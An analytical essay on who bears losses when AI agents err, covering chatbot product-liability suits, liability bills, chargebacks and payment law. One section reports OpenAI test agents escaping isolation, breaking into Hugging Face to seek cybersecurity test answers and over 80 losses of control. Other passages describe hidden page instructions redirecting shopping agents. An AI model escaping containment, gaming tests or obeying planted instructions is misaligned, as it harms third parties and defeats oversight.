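American courts are facing the same question in lawsuits over serious injury and death. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that its app was a service and that its chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let most of the case go ahead.

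According to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026), Conway treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in its design, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Conway wasn't prepared to decide at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

The ruling also kept Google in the case as the alleged maker of a component. A component maker can be liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially took part in building the part into a product and that integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Character.AI wouldn't have existed without technology and computing power that Google supplied. On this reasoning, a developer whose engineers help a travel company build its booking agent is more exposed to liability than one that only sells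 access to a model on standard terms.

*Garcia* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Conway was deciding whether the case could continue, so the ruling assumed the allegations were true. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before any trial, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

The next important rulings may come from San Francisco. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Superior Court there coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge without deciding their merits. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI released it without enough safety testing. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings. As of May 2026, the court had yet to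 decide the main legal questions, including whether ChatGPT is a product and whether OpenAI can use Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post.

Other claims involve people other than the chatbot's users. In May 2026 the family of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the attacker plan it. The victim was a bystander with no connection to OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states are also suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users.

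A claimant in many states has to show that the maker could have used a safer design. This is hard to show for a language model, because nobody programmed the particular sentence that did the harm. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that developers don't know precisely why a model makes the choices it does. Claimants have responded by focusing on the product around the model, such as its lack of safeguards to flag a dangerous conversation. For a booking agent, the missing safeguard would be something like a confirmation step. The travel company usually controls that step, so this argument may support a claim against the deployer rather than the developer.

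Ryan Calo thinks judges are unlikely to impose strict liability on makers of useful AI. If he is right, claimants will mostly have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards better controls, much as it has in computer security. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework when reasonable care can't remove the danger to third parties. The economic argument about overuse suggests that negligence is often inadequate in such cases.

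Negligence law also gives companies a reason to keep quiet about their models' risks. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observe in *Behind the Curtain* that developers who warn most honestly about their models create the most evidence that they foresaw the harm, and they expect company lawyers to discourage such warnings. Developers will reply that the same warnings show how seriously they took the risk. Strict liability would weaken the incentive because an ordinary claim wouldn't depend on what the developer knew, though a claim for punitive damages still would.

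### California's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, experimental AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and its investigation indicated that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

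OpenAI was both developer and deployer, since it had trained the models and was running them for its own research. No travel company had chosen the task, and no customer had given a careless instruction. Hugging Face was a bystander that couldn't have bargained with OpenAI over a test it didn't know about. The case for charging the developer is therefore much stronger than if an independent business had been running the agents.

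California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that the company's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the community shares.

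In its complaint, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing, and ignored or missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the figures are right, they support the argument that developers know far more about their models' failures than anyone else does.

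OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its notices to affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The court has not yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

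The first part of that reply could help or hurt OpenAI. Other companies' practices are evidence of what reasonable care requires. But in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Learned Hand held that an entire industry can be careless. And if every developer had already seen agents misbehave in this way, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

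The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it improperly obtained and give up profits from the alleged violations. It also wants civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But courts can count far more violations when a company has misled the public. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, based on a very large number of separate misleading communications about its surgical mesh.

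The suit doesn't seek compensation for Hugging Face's losses. Restitution under the Unfair Competition Law returns what a defendant took from someone. It doesn't ordinarily cover a victim's costs of investigating and repairing a break-in. Hugging Face would probably need to bring its own claim, for instance in negligence or under computer-crime laws that allow private suits. The EU's new directive wouldn't help a company in its position either.

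California makes a broader argument that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. This is a least-cost avoider argument, because one developer can contain its own tests far more cheaply than every owner of an internet-connected computer can prepare for them. Owners still need ordinary security against other attackers, but they shouldn't have to pay for extra protection against one company's research.

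### Bills that would change the rule

American legislators have proposed moving the law in both directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products nationwide. People could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would settle whether AI systems are products or services, a question *Garcia* left open, but claimants would still have to prove a defect or a failure of care in most cases.

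The bill had not become law by August 2026, when Axios reported that federal AI legislation was moving slowly. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

On 30 September 2026 a bipartisan group of senators called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for the models' misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Criminal penalties can deter people whom damages wouldn't deter, but they don't compensate victims, and they would make it even riskier to write an honest internal report of a near miss.

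Illinois's SB 3444 would protect developers of the most advanced models instead. As introduced in early 2026, the bill covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would not be liable for such a disaster if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a narrower federal proposal, would protect developers of tools that professionals use.

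SB 3444 would excuse ordinary carelessness where it does the most damage. A careless developer could be liable after injuring 99 people but protected after injuring 100. The case for the bill is that one unforeseeable catastrophe could bankrupt a useful company, and that a clear rule encourages developers to publish what they know. But publishing a safety report is a poor substitute for taking the precautions it describes. Legislators worried about bankruptcy can cap the developer's liability and require insurance or a compensation fund up to the cap, so that victims of the worst accidents don't receive less than victims of small ones.

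## When to charge merchants, banks and card networks

The consumer with the $800 hotel room will probably not sue the travel company, let alone the developer, because asking the bank that issued the card for the money back is much easier. If the bank agrees, the loss usually passes to the hotel, even though the hotel supplied exactly the room the agent ordered.

### How a chargeback moves the $800

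When the agent enters the card details, the hotel's bank sends a request through the card network to the issuing bank, which approves the payment. The issuing bank then pays the hotel's bank, which pays the hotel, and the firms along the way keep a fee. If a dispute succeeds, the money goes back along the same route.

| Step | Who is now $800 short |
|---|---|
| The hotel receives its money | Consumer |
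| The consumer disputes the charge, and the issuing bank refunds it for the time being | Issuing bank |
| The issuing bank sends a chargeback through the network and takes the money from the hotel's bank | Hotel's bank |
| The hotel's bank takes the money from the hotel | Hotel |
| The hotel contests the chargeback and wins | Consumer |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that the issuing bank can pass the loss from an unauthorised payment on to the merchant unless the merchant has enough evidence that the cardholder approved the payment. The card network writes the rules and settles disputes between the banks, but it seldom bears the loss. If the merchant has gone bankrupt, the merchant's bank usually has to absorb the loss.

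A chargeback can cost the hotel more than $800, because its bank often adds a fee. If the consumer cancels a month ahead, the hotel can probably resell the room, but if a chargeback arrives after the dates have passed, the hotel loses the payment and can no longer fill the room for those nights.

Who bears the loss from a chargeback also depends on which company charged the card. Here the hotel did, so it loses the $800. If the travel company, which built the agent, had sold the room and charged the card itself, it would have lost the $800 instead. The outcome doesn't depend on which company could have prevented the error. A card network could fix this by holding the company that runs an agent responsible for disputes about the agent's choices, whichever company took the payment. Networks already treat some online marketplaces as the merchant when a buyer disputes a sale by one of their sellers.

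### Why a person's approval is hard to prove

A hotel normally defeats a claim of fraud with evidence that the buyer was the cardholder. It may show that the order came from the cardholder's usual phone, or that the cardholder confirmed it through 3-D Secure, a system in which the issuing bank checks the buyer's identity during an online payment. If that check succeeds, the issuing bank usually bears any fraud loss. But an AI agent often places orders from a computer in a data centre while the cardholder is doing something else, which makes those orders hard for a fraud filter to distinguish from ones placed with a stolen card number.

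Payment firms are trying to fill this gap by recording what the user asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as described by Davis Wright Tremaine, uses two digitally signed records. An "Intent Mandate" holds the user's instructions, such as a price limit or a requirement that the rate be refundable. A "Cart Mandate" confirms the specific purchase, either because the user approved it or because the agent acted within the user's limits. For the hotel booking, the Intent Mandate would specify a refundable room on the right dates, while the Cart Mandate would show a non-refundable room on the wrong dates. The mismatch would support the consumer's claim and suggest that the agent made the mistake, but it would not show that the hotel had done anything wrong.

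ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, requires a person to approve every purchase. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items, total and chosen card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint, Face ID or a similar check. The card network then issues a substitute card number for the agent to use. *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (Newsroom America, 2026) adds that the approval creates a record of what the user authorised.

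The record of the user's approval may protect the hotel more than it protects the consumer. If the screen showed the wrong dates, a user who glanced at it and pressed a thumb to the phone has still approved them. The approval is much weaker evidence that the user accepted refund terms the screen left out. A card network that accepts approval as proof should therefore require the screen to show every condition in the user's request.

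Users may also stop approving each purchase. OpenAI expects them to delegate more to their agents over time, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). Without approval for each purchase, the original instruction will be the main evidence of what the user wanted.

### What American law requires of the bank

Two federal regulations limit the losses that an American bank can make a consumer bear. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account, and Regulation Z covers credit cards.

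Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or access codes to, unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* therefore concludes that once a consumer has handed over credentials, the law presumes a transfer is authorised, even if the agent exceeds its instructions.

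This wording doesn't fit AI agents well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits "person" to human beings and organisations, so the agent can't be the person who received the card. A court may treat a company that runs the agent as the recipient, but if the consumer runs it on a home computer, the court may treat the agent as a tool and the payment as the consumer's own. Neither reading helps the consumer. A consumer whose agent used a one-time substitute number has a better argument, since they never gave anyone the card itself, but a bank would reply that they had still authorised the agent to pay.

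Regulation Z's test is whether whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Implied authority covers what the agent must do to carry out the task, and apparent authority depends on what the hotel could reasonably believe from the cardholder's own conduct. State law determines whether any of these exists, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*. In a close human parallel from the bureau's comments, a cardholder who lends a card to a relative or co-worker must pay for purchases that exceed the permission given, until the cardholder tells the issuer that the person may no longer use the card.

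Credit-card users can also dispute charges for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If the merchant won't resolve a problem, they can raise their claim against the merchant with the card issuer, usually up to the amount still unpaid on that purchase and subject to other conditions. But according to the CFPB's comments, this right only preserves claims the consumer already has against the merchant. The consumer would have no claim for a broken promise against a hotel that supplied the room ordered, but may well have one against a travel company that promised a refundable room and took the payment itself.

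Business users have less protection because Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts. Goodwin explains that, for commercial transfers, state law generally binds a business to a payment nobody there authorised if its bank processed the payment in good faith under a reasonable security procedure that the business and bank had agreed on.

### Stolen cards, broken limits and vague instructions

Who should pay for the hotel booking depends on what went wrong, as three versions of it show. In the first, a thief steals the card number and books the room. In the second, the consumer sets a $500 limit and the agent spends $800. In the third, the consumer asks for "somewhere nice near the conference", and the agent books an expensive non-refundable room that technically fits the request.

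| What went wrong | US debit card | US credit card | UK card |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card number | Bank refunds all or most of it | Consumer owes nothing | Bank refunds it, unless it proves fraud or gross negligence |
| The agent exceeded its limit | Consumer probably pays | Consumer probably pays | Consumer pays if they approved the payment |
| The agent followed a vague request badly | Consumer pays | Consumer pays, unless the merchant broke a promise | Consumer pays if they approved the payment |

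Under the CFPB's comments, the consumer with the stolen credit card isn't liable for even the usual maximum of $50 if someone without authority orders online using only the details printed on the card. For debit cards, Davis Wright Tremaine put the usual maximum at $500 if the consumer gives the bank adequate notice.

A payment is harder to classify when a thief tricks the agent into making it. For example, a thief might hide instructions on a web page that cause the agent to send $800 to a fake hotel. OBA's *Reg E FAQs*, a guide for bankers, says that a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the consumer's access details through fraud. But in this case the agent had the details and made the payment, and the thief never obtained them.

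The consumer's best argument in the second version is that a limit can reduce apparent authority if the hotel or the bank can see it. The hotel can't see a limit typed into a private chat. But if the payment token carries a $500 limit, the hotel can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend $800, and the bank can decline the charge. Preventing the error this way costs far less than disputing it later, so there is a good case that banks that issue tokens to agents should bear losses above a limit they agreed to enforce.

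A token cannot enforce a condition that the user never stated. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight with one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The ticket meets every stated requirement, but the passenger may not be able to use it. The passenger could argue that a usable connection was an implied condition, but a bank clerk who handles card disputes is poorly placed to decide that.

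In the UK, the bank's liability depends largely on how the payment was approved. Coyle's *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* explains that under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the form agreed with their bank. That normally means entering a PIN or passing a fingerprint check, whether the consumer or an AI agent chose the items. If the rules required strong authentication and the bank did not apply it, the bank generally has to refund the payment. A British consumer could therefore get the $800 back if the agent paid without the required check, but not if the consumer approved the wrong dates with a fingerprint.

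The type of card also matters in Britain. Coyle notes that credit-card issuers commonly suspend a disputed charge while they investigate, whereas debit-card users have already lost the money and must try to recover it. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also makes credit-card issuers liable for a seller's breach of contract or misrepresentation on most purchases priced between £100 and £30,000. As in the United States, this protection helps the consumer much more if the travel company took the payment than if the hotel did.

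### Cooter and Rubin's three principles

Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin argue in *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987) that losses should fall on the party that can spread them most cheaply, and on the party that can reduce them at the least cost. Reducing losses includes developing better technology as well as taking everyday care. They also want rules that are cheap to enforce, because a dispute over fault can easily cost more than a small payment. They point out that consumers respond less than banks to liability rules, partly because few consumers know the rules.

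In the hotel room example, the first two aims conflict because the bank and the card network can spread the loss most easily but can do little to prevent a booking for the wrong date. A card dispute is easy to enforce, since the consumer fills in a form and the banks already have a system for moving the money.

A small fixed charge for the consumer, like the $50 cap on credit cards, is too small to make checking the hotel booking worthwhile, though it is simple and spreads most of the loss. With the developer's training and the travel company's date check in place, 0.5% of bookings fail before the consumer's review. The review catches four-fifths of those, so it prevents a failure in 0.4% of bookings, and it takes $1.50 worth of the consumer's time. A consumer who would lose only $50 per failure saves an average of $0.20 by checking. They would have to lose at least $375 per failure for the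 review to be worth their time.

A better rule would refund the whole $800 only if the consumer used the approval screen and the screen did not show the error. The approval record makes this condition easy to enforce. The bank should pay the consumer first and then collect from the travel company, which can improve the agent. This satisfies all three principles reasonably well, but existing chargeback rules don't provide for it when the hotel took the payment.

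### Levitin's objection to network rules

Card networks could add such a rule without waiting for a legislature, but Adam Levitin's *Private Disordering?* (2010) gives reasons to doubt that they would choose the right one. A hotel doesn't bargain with Visa over who pays for fraud, and most merchants can't afford to refuse the main cards. Levitin argues that the rules therefore reflect the market power of whoever writes them, not the efficient bargain that economists often presume private firms reach. As a result, he argues, losses often fall on the party least able to leave, even if it can do little to prevent them. He also notes that nearly identical card systems divide losses differently across countries, which would be odd if every division were efficient.

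The criticism applies strongly to AI agents. A network can advertise generous protection to cardholders and pay for it through chargebacks against hotels. Suppose hotels had to refund every failed booking, and the developer, the travel company and the consumer therefore stopped taking precautions. The expected loss would rise to $16 a booking. The hotel would then do best to spend $5 on offering free cancellation, whereas the cheapest plan has a total cost of $3.

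Card networks sometimes charge the party that failed to take a precaution. From October 2015, the main American networks put losses from counterfeit cards on whichever side, bank or merchant, had not adopted chip technology. Visa reported in 2019 that counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at merchants that had adopted chips. But merchants complained about the cost of new terminals, and some fraud moved online. A similar rule for AI agents would put the loss from a disputed purchase on the party that had not supplied its part of the record. The company running the agent would have to supply the user's instruction, and the merchant the terms it offered.

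### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

American Express went further in April 2026, announcing Agent Purchase Protection for errors by AI agents. Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, told *Fortune* that agents would improve and that customers confident enough to use them would bring the network more business. The company also claimed that checking agents and cardholders in advance would reduce disputes (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*).

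*The next generation of commerce* lists the conditions under which American Express covers an agent's error. The card must be an eligible US credit card, and the agent must be registered with the company and use its software kit. The agent must also have sent American Express the purchase intent that the cardholder authenticated. After an error, the cardholder must first try to return the purchase, if possible. American Express then covers the full price and other reasonable charges that resulted directly from the error. It may reject claims when it can't verify what the customer wanted, for example when the request used words like "best" or "really nice".

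Applied to hotel bookings, those terms suggest the following results:

| What happened | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored the recorded dates and the demand for a refundable rate | Covered, once the hotel has refused a refund |
| The request set a limit of $250 and the agent paid $290 | Covered |
| The request was for a "quiet" room and the agent chose one on a busy street | Doubtful, because "quiet" is subjective |
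| The request did not mention refunds and the agent chose a non-refundable rate | Probably not covered |
| The agent recorded the wrong dates and the consumer approved that record | Probably not covered |
| The agent was not registered | Not covered |

The example of a "quiet" room comes from Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error*. Excluding vague requests like this prevents claims from people who simply dislike a purchase, but it also excludes much of what people ordinarily ask for. Agents can reduce the problem by turning a vague request into one that can be checked before they buy. For example, an agent might ask the customer whether a room facing the courtyard would do, and record the answer.

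The terms leave unclear whether the authenticated intent is the consumer's original request or the final cart when the consumer asks for the right dates but then approves a cart with the wrong ones. If American Express chooses the cart, the protection will cover very little whenever a person approves each purchase. Choosing the original request would give consumers less reason to read the cart.

The promise looks affordable only for good agents. Suppose American Express keeps 2% of the price, or $16 on the $800 room. With all three precautions, the average loss is $0.80 a booking, or 5% of that fee. With none, the average loss is $16, which is the whole fee. Registration matters because American Express could then compare error rates across agents and suspend the worst ones, or charge their makers for the refunds. Without a step like this, the makers would have less reason to prevent errors,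 because someone else would pay for them.

There is no clear sign that the protection is in force. In its announcement, the company promised it "in the future". Its first agent service, ChatGPT Wallet, reached more cardholders in early December 2026, but *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) mentions only the benefits and protections already attached to each card. Cardholders should check the current terms before relying on any protection beyond those.

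Other payment firms have mostly promised better proof of what the user authorised, or their usual protections. Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies offering agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce the user's limits and keep records. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Mastercard's tokens tie a particular agent to a customer's account and instructions. Both networks protect cardholders from unauthorised charges, but that doesn't help someone whose authorised agent chose badly. When PayPal announced in October 2025 that its wallet would work in ChatGPT, it promised its normal buyer and seller protection. The buyer protection covers goods that never arrive or differ significantly from the seller's description, so it wouldn't normally cover a hotel room that matches its description but not the user's request.

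Link, a digital wallet owned by the payments company Stripe, holds the user responsible for the agent's mistakes. It won't review refund requests made on the grounds that the agent chose a different product, merchant or option than the user intended. It may refund a charge made without the user's biometric approval, but only up to $500, which would leave the user paying $300 of the hotel bill.

JPMorgan Chase blocks AI agents from shopping with card numbers that its customers have given them, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Blocking is a crude precaution, but it makes sense for a bank that can't see what the customer asked the agent to do. It also pushes customers towards tokens, which are easier to limit and cancel than card numbers.

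### What scam-loss schemes suggest

Britain and Singapore have tried different ways of sharing payment losses between firms. Both schemes deal with crime, not honest mistakes, so they are only partial models for AI agents.

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most consumers whom fraudsters trick into making bank transfers. The sending firm normally refunds the victim within five business days, up to £85,000, and recovers half from the firm that received the money. The sending firm may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. Having to pay half gives the receiving firm a reason to stop criminals from opening accounts.

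The Payment Systems Regulator reported that victims got back about £112 million in the scheme's first nine months, or 88% of the money lost in the claims it covered. The evidence on prevention is less encouraging. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted fewer such scams in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but total losses rose by 12%. Because these totals include some payments outside the scheme, and criminals change their methods, the figures don't show how large the losses would have been without the scheme.

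An equal split can also weaken the incentive to take precautions. If the travel company bore only half of each loss, its date check would cost $0.50 a booking but save it only $0.40, so it would drop the check. Splitting losses equally works best when both firms have precautions that save at least twice what they cost.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, assigns losses in a fixed order for certain phishing scams, in which criminals use fake messages and websites to steal account details. The bank pays the whole loss if it failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending real-time alerts or delaying risky activity after a customer sets up a new security token. If the bank met its duties but the telecom company failed in one of its own, such as filtering scam texts, the telecom company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

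Because a firm that skips a duty pays the whole loss, it has a stronger reason to comply than under an equal split. But customers get nothing when every firm has complied. The framework also excludes scams in which the victim authorised the payment. That leaves out most scam victims, since Singapore's police found that victims had made the transfers themselves in more than four-fifths of the scam cases reported in 2024.

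An ordered scheme would suit AI purchases better than an equal split, because each firm's duties are easy to list and check. The company running the agent would pay if it had no record of the user's instruction, ignored a recorded condition or bought when the refund terms were unclear. Otherwise, the merchant would pay if its page had been false or misleading. If neither had to pay, legislators would have to choose between leaving the loss with the consumer, as Singapore does, and spreading it through card fees, as the American Express promise would. The British system of refunding the victim first would still be worth copying, since consumers shouldn't have to wait while two companies argue over logs.

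Coyle points out that neither scheme clearly covers a fraudster who deceives an AI agent into paying. The payment may count as authorised although no person made a decision at the time. Under British rules, reimbursement depends on whether a consumer was deceived and how careful they were, and both tests are hard to apply to software. A legislator could close this gap by treating a deception of the agent as a deception of its user.

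### The merchants' case against paying

The hotel can fairly object to paying for a fault in somebody else's software. It never saw the consumer's request. It received an ordinary booking with valid payment details, kept a room free and may have turned other guests away. It didn't choose the agent and can't repair it, so charging the hotel does little to prevent the error. The hotel will also recover the cost from all its guests, including those who book for themselves.

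Refunds for agent errors could also attract false claims. Goodwin expects some people who regret a purchase to describe it as a failure of delivery, and warns that processors may penalise or drop merchants with high chargeback rates. Large merchants can make the agent's provider accept this risk by contract, but small ones usually can't. Toohey (2026), in *Bloomberg calls chargebacks "friendly fraud"*, reports that Americans filed 158 million card disputes in 2025, 29% more than in 2021. Most of these didn't involve AI agents, and the total includes valid claims. PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) describes a survey in which false claims made up 4.5% of the money lost to fraud, about twice their share a year earlier. These figures support requiring evidence for disputes, but hardly justify abolishing them.

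Merchants who expect to pay for agents' mistakes can refuse to serve agents. Some already ban them, as Steele notes, and others block them by accident because their fraud filters can't distinguish a customer's agent from a hostile bot. Widespread blocking would keep consumers from using even useful agents. Merchants therefore need a way to identify each agent and see its record, so they can accept reliable agents without paying for the mistakes of unreliable ones.

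A hotel can cheaply accept an early cancellation after an agent's mistake. American airlines must generally let passengers cancel without charge within 24 hours of booking, or hold the fare for that long, if the flight is at least a week away. A similar rule for hotels would cost far less than free cancellation up to the day of arrival. If consumers found half of the remaining wrong bookings within a day, the rule would save $0.40 a booking, and it would be worthwhile if hotels lost less than that in sales. The requirement in American Express's terms to try a return first would also work better if merchants accepted early cancellations.

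### When the merchant's page misled the agent

The case for charging the hotel is much stronger if its own page caused the mistake. Only the hotel can correct its prices and refund terms, and correcting them once protects every later buyer. In the test purchases described earlier, one hotel revealed its cancellation terms only in the reservation confirmation. If an agent had been told to book a refundable room there, its maker should have designed it to stop before booking, but the hotel created the uncertainty and profited from it.

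A sensible test is whether the hotel's page would have misled a careful person with the same request. If so, the hotel should pay, even if the reader was a machine. A Federal Trade Commission rule in force since May 2025 already requires American hotels to show a total price that includes mandatory fees, though not taxes. A hotel that hides a $60 resort fee from both people and agents has no good defense in a dispute over that $60.

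The rule should be stricter for hidden text aimed at agents. A person reading the page would never see an instruction such as "ignore the user's budget", so the ordinary test would miss it. The merchant should bear the loss even if a better agent would have ignored the instruction. The same should apply if the page shows agents one set of terms and people another.

The case for charging the hotel is weaker when its page is clear to people but confuses software. Small hotels can't test their websites against every agent, and a travel company can tell its agent to stop when it can't read something. Merchants that want agents' business still have reason to supply their terms in a form software can read. American Express plans to let merchants share the contents of the cart, which Gebb told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) could ease disputes. A hotel that sent "non-refundable, 21 to 23 June" with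 the payment request would have strong evidence that it hadn't hidden those terms.

Contract law may also stop a merchant from exploiting a mistake it knows about. The leading case on automated trading is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's Court of Appeal. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, the trading firm B2C2's software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, but the court held that it had no right to. The majority decided whether B2C2 had known of the buyers' mistake by looking at what its programmer knew, because the software itself couldn't know anything. On that reasoning, the hotel could keep the $800 if its system had accepted the booking in the ordinary way, but not if its programmers had designed the page to profit from agents' mistakes.

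## When to leave the loss with the user

If the hotel, the bank and the companies behind the agent can all refuse to pay, the consumer bears the $800 loss. The law leaves a loss with the person who suffers it unless that person has a claim against someone else. There are also good reasons to leave part of the loss with the consumer.

The consumer sets the task and its limits, and decides whether the agent may pay without asking. Only the consumer knows whether the trip might be cancelled, and so how much a refundable rate is worth. The consumer also saves the time it would have taken to book by hand.

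Users often don't know what they want before they see the options, though this argument assumes they do. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants often didn't mention a preference, such as the brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent going against it. A consumer's failure to mention the refund terms is therefore weak evidence that they accepted the risk.

A second reason is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else pays. With the developer's training and the travel company's date check in place, one booking in 1,000 fails for customers who review and one in 200 for those who don't. Suppose the company refunds every failure and half its customers review. Refunds then average $2.40 a booking, which every customer pays in the fee. Careful customers cause only $0.80 of refunds per booking but pay the same fee, and they also spend $1.50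 worth of time on the review, so they would be better off skipping it. If they all did, refunds would rise to an average of $4.00 a booking.

Refunds can make people careless, but so can an AI system that usually works well. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Making users pay for mistakes won't necessarily prevent that kind of carelessness.

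### Choosing to rely on an agent

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI system, such as a client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool, from people who are harmed by one without having any say, such as a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car.

If a client bears the loss from an AI tool's bad advice, the client has a reason to consider how far to trust the tool. A client who knew exactly how often the tool failed could also compare it with others, and developers would then have to compete on reliability. But a cyclist hit by a car may not know that the car contains AI. Leaving the loss with the cyclist would prevent nothing, so Herbosch would allow outsiders to claim against both the developer and whoever chose to use the system.

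Herbosch would make developers liable even to willing users, because developers can't fully predict what their systems will do and so can't fully inform users. He would reduce the award when the user was careless, and expect more care from users who had better information. A consumer who has read that the agent gets the dates wrong in one booking in 200 can decide how carefully to check them, which isn't possible with only a warning that "AI can make mistakes."

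Users also vary in how much choice they have about using an agent. An employee may have to use the agent their employer picked, and a traveller may find that the airline has replaced its telephone line with an agent.

Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, ask whether the risk of error is now so well known that customers accept it just by using an agent. They point to section 10(2) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have enacted. On their reading, customers can reverse a purchase if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, and no contract can take this right away. A court might read the section more narrowly, because it covers errors that a person makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and here the agent made the error. The principle that users shouldn't pay for mistakes they had no chance to correct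 is still a good one.

### Can people catch the errors?

The case for making consumers review bookings depends heavily on the assumption in the hotel example that their review catches 80% of the remaining errors. Without a review, the expected loss is $4.00 a booking, so a review that costs $1.50 is worthwhile only if it catches at least 37.5% of those errors.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested this kind of checking with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that the automatic checks caught in two, and contained an error that they missed in two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

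Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The rate was 28% in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. In 79% of the cases where they missed an error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a ticked box confirming that a user has checked is weak evidence that the user checked well.

At the overall rate, the hotel review would save $1.58 for $1.50 of effort. At the first-round rate, it would save only $1.11 and not be worth doing. Consumers would probably do better than the programmers did, because comparing two dates is much easier than finding a flaw in code. But the programmers were in a laboratory with nothing else to do, so they may have been more attentive than consumers would be.

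Participants also quickly became less alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after an error the checks had exposed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, but a consumer whose agent gets 199 of 200 bookings right will nearly always be reviewing after a long run of correct ones.

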